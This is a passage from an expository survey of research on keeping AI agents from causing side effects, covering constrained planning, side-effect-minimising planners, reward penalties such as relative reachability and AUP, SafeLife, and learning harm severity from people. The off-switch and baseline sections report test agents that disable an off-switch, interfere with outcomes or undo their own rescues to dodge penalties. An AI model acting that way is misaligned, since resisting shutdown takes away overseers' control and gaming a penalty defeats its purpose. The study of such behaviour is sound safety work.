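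The new problems also had only one constraint each on average. The new compilers did badly on the 2021 problems, which can have hundreds. In the three domains where Mantenoglou and colleagues could run all three compilers, TCORE solved 194 of 271 problems, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. The new compilers put many constraints into each general action, and LAMA often ran out of memory before it could start searching. TCORE changes only the particular actions that can affect a constraint. Handling many constraints matters for avoiding side effects because an agent on a real computer would have many things to protect.

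Later work suggests that compilation need not be the bottleneck. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes an automaton-based compiler for robot planning whose running time grows in proportion to the number of constraints. In tests on published PDDL3 problems with up to 128 constraints, grounding still took most of the time.

### States from which violation is inevitable

Many safety rules forbid a condition throughout the plan. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this special case, which is equivalent to an always constraint requiring the condition to be false. A planner can enforce an avoid condition without compilation by pruning (discarding) every state in which the condition is true.

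Pruning is enough to keep the plan safe, but it can waste a lot of time. Suppose a robot carrying a box can enter a corridor through a door that locks behind it, and a vase blocks the only way out. Once inside, the robot cannot deliver the box without breaking the vase. The planner still discards none of the states with the robot in the corridor, because the vase is intact in all of them. If the robot can flip ten light switches before going in, the planner may search all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the corridor.

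Steinmetz and colleagues have the planner look for traps. A trap is a set of states that meets two requirements:

- Any goal state in the set violates the avoid condition.
- Any step out of the set starts or ends in a state that violates the avoid condition.

From inside a trap, the agent can't reach the goal without a violation, so the planner can discard every state in it. The planner learns traps from failed searches. When it has explored a group of states and found that every way out leads to states it has already ruled out, it looks for a short description that covers the group. For each state, it starts with one fact that conflicts with the goal, such as "the robot is holding the box", and adds facts only until the states covered by the description again have no other way out. Here it would add that the robot is in the corridor but leave out the light switches, which lets it skip the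 other 1,023 versions.

The planner can also build traps before it starts searching. It lists all combinations of, say, two facts and removes those from which the agent could reach the goal or escape without a violation. Combinations of four or more facts usually took too long to process.

The experiments covered 573 problems with a solution and 290 without one. Some came from existing domains whose original designers had written the rules into the action descriptions. Steinmetz and colleagues explain in a technical appendix that, in one of these domains, a repairer must not remove a fridge's compressor while any of its screws are fastened. Others were transport problems with forbidden combinations of roads.

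| Method | Solved, of 573 with a solution | Proved unsolvable, of 290 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Compile into every action's preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Compile into an automaton | 93 | 40 |
| Compile into a derived fact that actions check | 152 | 65 |
| Prune forbidden states | 271 | 83 |
| Prune, with traps built beforehand and learned | 279 | 139 |

Compilation did poorly because rewriting a complicated condition in the form the planner needs can make it exponentially longer. TCORE wasn't among the compilers tested, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning would beat it. Traps hardly helped on problems that had a solution, but with them the planner recognised two thirds more unsolvable problems. This may be the more useful result for an agent that is supposed to decline harmful orders, because the agent can tell the user that no safe plan exists if its planner proves this, but not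 if the planner merely runs out of time.

### What the guarantee covers

Bonassi and colleagues prove that a problem compiled with TCORE has a solution exactly when the original problem has one. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that both of their compilers leave the set of valid plans unchanged, apart from LCC's finishing action. If the software has no bugs, every plan the planner returns therefore obeys every hard constraint in every state the domain model predicts.

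The proofs, like Weld and Etzioni's method, assume that the domain model's predictions are correct. If the tape drive reports success but writes nothing, the planner still treats thesis-on-tape as true after copying and allows the deletion. The agent then deletes the only copy of the thesis, even though its plan provably satisfies both constraints.

The planner also predicts only the states between actions. If the domain model describes moving a folder as a single action, it contains no state in which the move is half finished, so an always constraint can't protect the files from a power cut during the move. To catch the faulty drive, the user could write the constraints in terms of a fluent such as tape-verified, which becomes true only when the agent reads the tape back and compares it with the original. This would work if the agent stopped whenever the comparison failed. In a classical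 domain model the comparison always succeeds, so the program that carries out the plan would have to check the result.

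## Planning to minimise side effects nobody listed

Constraints and preferences protect only what somebody thought to write down. Klassen and colleagues instead tell the planner to reach the goal with as few side effects as possible. The planner can count as side effects the facts its plan changes, the other agents' plans it breaks, or the other agents' goals it puts out of reach. Counting facts requires only the domain model. Counting plans or goals also requires a list of what other agents might want to do afterwards, but nobody has to foresee how the acting agent could get in their way.

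### Three ways to count

A fluent counts as changed if it is true at the start and false at the end, or if it is false at the start, true at the end and not part of the goal. Klassen and colleagues call a plan fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal changes fewer fluents. They treat this as one case of a broader idea, choosing the plan whose final state is closest to the initial state by some distance measure. A designer could give a broken vase more weight in that measure, but would have to think of the vase in advance.

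If every fact has the same weight, the count can favour the worst plan. In the disk job, suppose the domain model has a fluent for each log. Deleting the thesis (route A) changes one fact. Backing it up first (route B) changes two, because the new tape copy is also a change. Compressing the five logs the agent would need to compress (route C) changes five, so a planner that minimises changed facts deletes the thesis without a backup.

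The other two counts measure how the changes affect whoever uses the environment next. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who each cook alone in a shared kitchen but should leave it fit for the next cook. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached a goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards by any sequence of its own actions. It has a policy side effect if the other agent could have reached the goal by following a particular policy before the plan, but that policy no longer works.

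A plan that puts a goal out of another agent's reach also breaks every policy that would have reached it. Breaking a policy doesn't always put the goal out of reach, because the other agent may find another way, but it can still do harm. Klassen and McIlraith point out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* that the other agent has to plan again, and may not know that its old plan has stopped working.

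Suppose the owner of the thesis wants to open it next and plans to open it directly from the disk. The owner can also copy folders back from tape.

| Route | Facts changed | Owner's plan | Owner's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 1 | Broken | Out of reach |
| B: copy to tape, then delete | 2 | Broken | Within reach |
| C: compress five logs | 5 | Works | Within reach |

A planner that protects the owner's goal rejects route A and accepts either of the others. If it protects the owner's plan, it chooses route C.

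This work was inspired by penalties that encourage a learning agent to preserve its own future abilities, but an agent can do that and still reduce what others are able to do. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

### Scoring lost goals

Let H be a list of pairs ⟨Ĝ, *i*⟩, where Ĝ is a goal that agent *i* might pursue, and let *w*(Ĝ, *i*) be the weight of that pair. If the acting agent's plan π ends in state *s*, its score for lost goals is

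score(π) = Σ *w*(Ĝ, *i*) · 𝕀(agent *i* cannot reach Ĝ from *s*),

where the sum covers every pair in H. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A plan is goal-preserving if no other plan has a lower score. The score for broken plans has the same form, but pairs each goal with a policy instead of an agent. Both lists include only goals that are within reach at the start, so the acting agent isn't charged for what was already impossible.

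The weights can represent how important it is to keep each option open, or they can represent probabilities. If *w*(Ĝ, *i*) is the probability that agent *i* will act next and pursue Ĝ, the score is the probability that the next agent cannot achieve its goal.

### The oil truck

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a robot truck that has to cross a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals, so the plan scores 3 when every weight is set to 1.

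The truck can also clean up to three cells. In one plan, it cleans cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. Only the wood is out of reach, so the score for lost goals is 1. But the truck's plan breaks two of the animals' three plans, because the raccoon also has to take a different path to the fountain than it had planned.

Klassen and McIlraith describe another plan, in which the truck cleans different cells and the beaver can reach both the tree and the wood. This also loses one goal, the fountain, but breaks only one plan. To save all three goals, the truck would have to clean four cells.

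With equal weights, the two cleaning plans tie on lost goals. Suppose instead that the raccoon will act next with probability 0.6, and the beaver will head for the tree or the wood with probability 0.2 each. Losing the wood then scores 0.2 and losing the fountain 0.6, so the truck should keep the fountain within reach.

### Compiling the counts into costs

Klassen and colleagues turn each count into a planning problem with action costs, so that an ordinary planner can minimise it. To count changed facts, they add an action called "end", which the planner can take only once it has reached the goal. After that, the agent's real actions are no longer available. The planner must then take a bookkeeping action for each fluent outside the goal, much like "collect" and "forgo" in Percassi and Gerevini's compiler. The action is free if the fluent has its original value and costs 1 if the fluent has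 changed. For route B, the compiled plan is:

1. Copy the thesis to tape and delete it from the disk.
2. End the acting phase.
3. Pay 1 because the thesis is no longer on the disk.
4. Pay 1 because there is now a copy on tape.
5. Confirm, at no cost, that each of the five logs is unchanged.

The real actions cost nothing in the compiled problem, so the total cost of 2 is the number of changed facts.

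This adapts a compilation from *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009). Soft goals are facts that a plan earns utility for achieving but doesn't have to achieve. If *u*(π) is the utility of the soft goals that plan π achieves minus the cost of its actions, and *U* is the total utility of all the soft goals, the compiled version of π costs *U* − *u*(π). Since *U* is the same for every plan, the lowest-cost compiled plan corresponds to the original plan with the highest *u*. A penalty on a condition can be handled the same way, as a reward for its negation.

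Keyder and Geffner also fix the order of the bookkeeping actions, and Klassen and colleagues do the same. Otherwise, the seven bookkeeping actions in the example could come in 5,040 orders, and the planner might waste time comparing them.

To count broken plans, the compiler regresses the other agent's goal through the last action of its plan, then through the last two, and so on, which gives a condition for each point in the plan. For the last two steps of the raccoon's walk, the condition is that the raccoon is two steps from the fountain on its planned path and the cells ahead are free of oil. If any of these conditions holds when the truck has finished, the planner can record the raccoon's plan as intact without penalty. Otherwise it incurs a penalty equal to the plan's weight. The other agent can therefore start its plan partway through if the acting agent happens to have done some of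 the work.

Counting lost goals is harder, because the planner has to find out what each agent could still do. The compiled plan has these steps:

1. The truck reaches the factory.
2. A "clone" action copies the value of every fluent.
3. A "reset" action restores the copied values and lets one of the listed agents act.
4. If that agent reaches its goal, the planner records this at no cost. Otherwise it pays the goal's weight.
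5. The planner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has dealt with every pair in H.

The truck carries out only the first step, and the rest is hypothetical. The reset makes the raccoon start from the state the truck left, instead of the state after the beaver's walk. The preliminary report used a separate copy of the fluents for each goal, so 50 goals would have required 51 versions of every fluent, whereas "clone" and "reset" require only two.

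Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the lowest-cost compiled plan always begins with a plan that has the lowest possible score. The proof also gives some assurance if the planner runs out of time and returns a higher-cost plan. The planner can't record a goal as reached unless the agent reaches it, so the true score for lost goals is never higher than the compiled plan's cost.

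### Between a hard constraint and a penalty

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith later summarised the method in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* as creating a preference against each side effect that might be negative. These preferences are soft constraints, so the truck may cut an animal off from its goal and incur a stated penalty, but it must still reach the factory. If every route cuts off all three goals, the truck drives anyway, whereas a hard constraint protecting those goals would have prevented it from leaving.

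Like a penalty, the method adds up numbers for the damage. In a Markov decision process, however, the penalty is weighed against the reward for the task. If the penalty weight is too high, the agent may do nothing, and if it is too low, the agent may ignore the damage. In the compiled problem, the weights are compared only with each other, so doubling all of them doesn't change which plan is best. Designers therefore don't have to decide how much a fountain is worth compared with a delivery, but they also can't tell the truck to stay put when the damage is too great.

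The planner also assigns zero cost to real actions, so it would make the truck drive 1,000 extra cells to save one goal, and it may return the longer of two equally harmless plans. In their conference slides, Klassen and colleagues list the trade-off between a plan's cost and its side effects as future work.

The planner always accepts the least harmful plan it can find, so a separate check has to decide whether that plan is acceptable. Klassen and McIlraith suggest looking for landmarks, conditions that occur at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Many planners already compute landmarks to guide their search. If a landmark is dangerous, no plan can avoid it, so the agent could decline the task.

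### Results in four domains

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck problem and on problems they adapted from three competition domains. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on painted ones. In storage, hoists move crates. Every weight was 1. Each cell in the table gives the count for a standard plan, followed by the same count for a plan that minimises it.

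| Problem | Facts changed | Plans broken | Goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil truck | 17 → 13 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| Zenotravel a | 7 → 5 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Zenotravel b | 5 → 5 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Zenotravel c | 5 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Floortile a | 6 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Floortile b | 5 → 1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Floortile c | 5 → 1 | 8 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Storage a | 5 → 5 | 5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Storage b | 8 → 5 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
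| Storage c | 14 → 10 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 0 |
| Total | 77 → 50 | 40 → 11 | 6 → 1 |

The planner preserved most of the plans it was told to protect. There is less evidence on goals, because seven of the ten standard plans lost none of the listed goals, so there was nothing to improve in those cases. Klassen and colleagues say it is hard to draw conclusions because the counts depend so much on the domain.

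Minimising changed facts did little for the other agents. Across the ten problems, it reduced broken plans from 40 to 33 and lost goals from 6 to 4. The truck changed four fewer facts but still cut the animals off from all three goals. In the first floortile problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed two facts instead of six, but it made a goal unreachable that the standard plan had left reachable. The method counts every changed fact equally, whether it concerns a tile that another robot needs or one that nobody will use.

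All three methods took about ten times as long as standard planning or longer. Standard planning needed half a second or less per problem. Planning to protect goals was the slowest, at 14 to 97 seconds, because the planner also had to look for a way to reach each listed goal. Compilation added as much as 18 seconds.

Klassen and colleagues then repeated the last storage problem with extra objects irrelevant to the task. One version added one duplicate of every object except the hoists, and another added two. The side effects stayed the same, but the times changed.

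| Time in seconds | No duplicates | One duplicate | Two duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Compiling to count facts | 0.9 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| Planning to count facts | 7.0 | 44.0 | 163.5 |
| Planning to count broken plans | 5.7 | 48.8 | 159.3 |
| Planning to count lost goals | 16.2 | 21.0 | 53.7 |

Counting lost goals seems to perform best, but Klassen and colleagues used a different planner for it, which may explain the difference. Their compiler grounds the whole problem first, as TCORE does, so every irrelevant object adds to the work. This is a more serious obstacle than a tenfold slowdown on small problems, because an office computer may hold thousands of files unrelated to the agent's job.

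### Harm the counts miss

The planner can't count an effect that its domain model leaves out. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise acknowledge in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that they built the test domains by hand to include the relevant facts, such as oil on a cell, and also wrote the lists of possible goals by hand. They suggest that domain models learned from data might record more facts, and that a system could also learn other agents' likely goals, such as that visitors to a library often want to check out a book. A designer could instead list every possible goal, but with 20 fluents there are over a million sets of facts that each agent might want to make true.

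Some side effects damage people's knowledge. If a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, its owner can still reach all the pans but no longer knows where they are. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith therefore developed a planner that can also handle preferences about what other agents believe.

A goal also counts as lost only if it is completely out of reach. If the raccoon has to walk ten times as far to the fountain, the score for lost goals doesn't change. The planner considers each goal separately, as if only one more agent would ever act. If an office robot uses all but one sheet of the printer paper, the planner counts none of its colleagues' goals as lost, because any one of them could still print a page, even though only one will get to.

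The method assumes that other agents wait until the plan is finished, so it overlooks temporary harm. Klassen and McIlraith describe an agent that leaves the front door open while it goes shopping and locks it on returning. The final state is harmless, but a burglar could have come in meanwhile. They propose adding up the distance from the initial state after every action:

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₀) + *d*(*s*₂, *s*₀) + … + *d*(*s*ₖ, *s*₀).

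The open door would then count once for every step it stays open. They left the computation of such plans to future work.

Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the goals on the list can also make things worse for anyone whose goals aren't on it. Suppose the only tape in the disk job holds a colleague's backup, and the list includes the thesis owner's goals but not the colleague's. The agent may overwrite the backup to keep the thesis recoverable, whereas a standard planner would delete the thesis and leave the tape untouched. Klassen and colleagues add that someone could deliberately use similar techniques to restrict what other agents can do.

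Experiments with learning agents suggest that harm to people left out of the objective may be common. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase one user's influence over what happens in small grid worlds. They then compared a bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Those percentages don't apply to the planner, which protects a list of goals instead of maximising one person's influence. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding a learning agent partly for the returns that other agents can expect after it has acted.

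## Penalties in the reward, fixed or learned

A planner that minimises side effects compares only plans that reach its goal. A reinforcement-learning agent has a single total to maximise, so damage affects its choices only if it lowers that total. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such a penalty. At each step, the agent receives

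*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁),

where *r* is the reward for the task, β is the penalty weight, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, and *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible actions. An agent that must never make the starting state unreachable can't make an omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works only if the designer picks a suitable penalty weight β. A poor choice of baseline or measure can also give the agent new incentives to do harm.

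### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but then the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish exists, as it could at the start. The agent can avoid the resulting penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

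The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step the vase stays intact. To avoid further penalties, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

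*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both states and compares what happens. This requires a model of the environment.

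Rollouts can remove an agent's incentive to prevent delayed damage from its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it would close the door, for the same reason that it put the rescued vase back on the belt. The incentive to undo effects is therefore useful when the effects are damage, but it interferes with the task when they are what the agent was meant to achieve.

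Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, letting go of the wheel at almost any moment leads to a crash. A driving agent with a stepwise baseline is not penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that such an agent might even let go of the wheel as the least disruptive action.

### Three measures

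An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. If the fastest route takes *N* steps, then *R*(*x*; *y*) = γᴺ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. If there is no route, *R*(*x*; *y*) = 0. When actions have uncertain results, *R*(*x*; *y*) is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy. The deviation of the current state *s* from the baseline state *s*′ is then 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′). This reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

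Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state *x* in the set of states *S*, and averaging the losses:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn under auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* now and acted optimally afterwards, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

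*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the task reward and λ the penalty weight. The hope is that an agent that stays able to earn many arbitrary rewards also stays able to do what its designers really wanted.

The future-task method adds a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. It imagines that the agent will get a second task in the same environment, which is to reach some goal state *i* with probability *F*(*i*). The added reward is

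β · *D*(*s*) · Σ *F*(*i*) · γ^*N*ᵢ(*s*),

where *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps from *s* to the goal, and *D*(*s*) is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that. In this form, the agent has an incentive to interfere with any event that would make future tasks harder. Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a world with two states, in which doing nothing leads irreversibly from the first to the second. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to block the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal. To remove this incentive, they replace *N*ᵢ(*s*) with the larger of *N*ᵢ(*s*) and *N*ᵢ(*s*′), where *s*′ is the inaction baseline. The agent then earns nothing extra for keeping a goal closer than it would have been by default.

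### The thesis in four states

A simplified version of the disk job has four states. In Full, the disk is full and the thesis is on it. In Compressed, the agent has compressed the logs. In Taped, the thesis is only on tape, and in Gone, it no longer exists. The agent can go from Full to any other state in one step and return from Compressed or Taped in one step, but it can't leave Gone. The task scores are the same as before. Nothing changes unless the agent acts, so all three baselines are Full.

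With γ = 0.9, the reachability of Full from itself is 1, and that of each other state is 0.9. From Taped, it is 0.9 for Full, 1 for Taped, and 0.81 for both Compressed and Gone. From Gone, it is 1 for Gone and 0 for everything else. The relative reachability penalties are therefore

Taped: (0.1 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.07,
Gone: (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.7.

In this example, AUP uses one random auxiliary reward function, which pays 0.2 per step in Full, 0.5 in Compressed, 0.9 in Taped and 0.4 in Gone. An agent maximising this reward would move to Taped and stay there. It can earn 7.67 in total if it first does nothing for a step, but only 3.8 if it first deletes the thesis. The scaled penalty for deletion is therefore (7.67 − 3.8) / 7.67 ≈ 0.50.

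| Final state | Task score | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty | Future-task reward with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.925 |
| Compressed | 5 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.855 |
| Taped | 8 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.855 |
| Gone | 9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.225 |

The last three columns have not yet been multiplied by the weight β. Under relative reachability, the agent deletes the thesis if β is below about 1.6, moves it to tape if β is between 1.6 and 114, and does nothing if β is higher. The future-task reward creates the same incentives, because each state's future-task reward is 0.925 minus its relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that this equivalence holds whenever the result of every action is certain.

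The random function contains no information about theses, yet its largest penalty is for deletion, because an agent in Gone can't pursue any other reward. But a penalty based on one random function is noisy. With the values above, AUP prefers tape to deletion once λ exceeds about 2.4, but if the function had given a reward of 1 per step in Gone instead of 0.4, λ would have to exceed about 12.

### Results in small grid worlds

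Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments confirmed most of these predictions. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most of the discounted penalties made it put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems. In the Sokoban-like box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, simple unreachability failed with every baseline. The agent has to move the box irreversibly in any case, so it received the same penalty whether or not it pushed the box into a corner.

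For each penalty, they chose the weight β that gave the best result on a performance score hidden from the agent. The results therefore show how well each penalty can work when β is well chosen, but a designer who hasn't foreseen the side effects would have no such score for choosing it.

Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests included an off-switch. If the agent does nothing, the switch shuts it down before it can reach its goal, so the agent has a reason to disable the switch. Disabling it increases what the agent can achieve, which is why AUP penalises gains as well as losses in that ability. The table shows which agents behaved as intended in five environments.

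| Agent | Crate | Pedestrian | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
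| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Full AUP had a perfect model of its environment and compared outcomes nine steps ahead. The version without a model looked only one step ahead, so disabling the switch seemed to change little. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. However, penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

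The 2020 tests of the future-task method used a more practical rule, setting the weight β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. The table gives the average number of harmful events per episode. In the coin puzzles, the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't recover them.

| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
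|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the last puzzle. These environments also didn't include the vase on a belt, where offsetting had shown up and the inaction baseline may well have failed again.

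### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in larger and less predictable worlds. SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives if it has two or three. The agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward but are easily disrupted. The side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so the score compares averages over 1,000 states.

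As a first attempt, Wainwright and Eckersley penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, and tested the agent on 100 fixed levels of each type. A penalty weight of 1 gave the best compromise, but the agents still did a lot of damage. With higher weights, they tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, the penalty encouraged them to destroy the newly created patterns.

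Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many for the agent to learn to pursue a reward that assigns a random number to each one. They instead trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, to reduce each view of the grid to a single number, and used this number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent 100,000 steps exploring at random to train the autoencoder and a million learning to pursue the auxiliary reward. It then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the tasks had slightly different schedules. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

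| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty on every changed cell. The agent trained with it caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where nothing moved by itself, but always earned less reward. Near spawners, it wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP was the only method that cut side effects in all four tasks without giving up much of the reward, which was an advance on the grid-world results.

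The size of the improvement is less certain. In separate runs on the first task, AUP with its default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when the training set contained more levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why, since using more had helped in the grid worlds. When they raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

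Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), made this work part of a broader study of how to keep AI systems from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) introduced a method that builds on AUP and adjusts the penalty weight during use to meet a chosen rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Learning severity from people

None of these formulas takes into account which changes people consider bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn this from feedback. They also directly limit how much expected task reward the agent may give up, and the people in charge set this limit, called the slack. Among the policies within the slack, the agent chooses the one with the least severe predicted side effects.

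In the disk job, a slack of 1 lets the agent move the thesis to tape, which scores 8 instead of 9. With a slack of 0.5, the agent deletes the thesis however severe it predicts the loss to be, because no other route scores at least 8.5. The method is meant only for side effects milder than the loss of a thesis.

They also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The agent solves the task once as usual and once without any harmful action, and the slack is the difference in expected reward. For the disk job, it is 9 − 8 = 1. If the task can't be solved without harmful actions, people have to choose the slack themselves. The calculation assumes that the agent already knows which actions are harmful, so it needs feedback first.

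| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every action with a side effect | The agent can't separate mild from severe effects |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild effects |
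| Corrections | A person watches, stops the agent and names a better action | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | A person does the task, and the agent treats its own differing choices as harmful | The agent learns nothing about situations not shown |
| Exploration | The agent tries actions and receives penalties | Unsafe outside a simulator in some settings |

The agent uses this feedback to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts severity from features such as the floor type and whether the robot is pushing a box.

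Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on simulated box-pushing and driving, with a penalty of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. In the driving task, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Corrections required the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples, while demonstrations didn't always help, even when the agent received more of them. Exploration also worked well, apparently because the agent mostly explored near its usual route, where the information was most useful.

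Strict approval did worse in box-pushing problems where every route had side effects, because the agent couldn't tell which route was least harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that people could change the environment in such cases, for instance by removing the rug.

They also compared their method with a version of the relative reachability penalty that they had modified to use a learned model of side effects. The modified penalty did poorly with that model, but much better with a perfect one. Since they had to change the penalty to fit their setting, these results are weak evidence of how the original would compare.

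The agent's description of its state matters more than the type of feedback. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the box-pushing robot's state, all the feedback methods performed worse, because the robot could not distinguish the pushes people objected to from the ones they accepted.

### Training small language-model agents on their mistakes

Language-model agents act through tools, such as commands that send an email or cancel an order. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested whether training small models on examples of harmful tool use makes them safer. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which each tool has a label for its effect. A tool is "destructive" if nobody can undo its effect, as with sending an email, deleting an event or paying for an order. A program replays the agent's actions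 and checks, among other things, that the user confirmed every destructive one.

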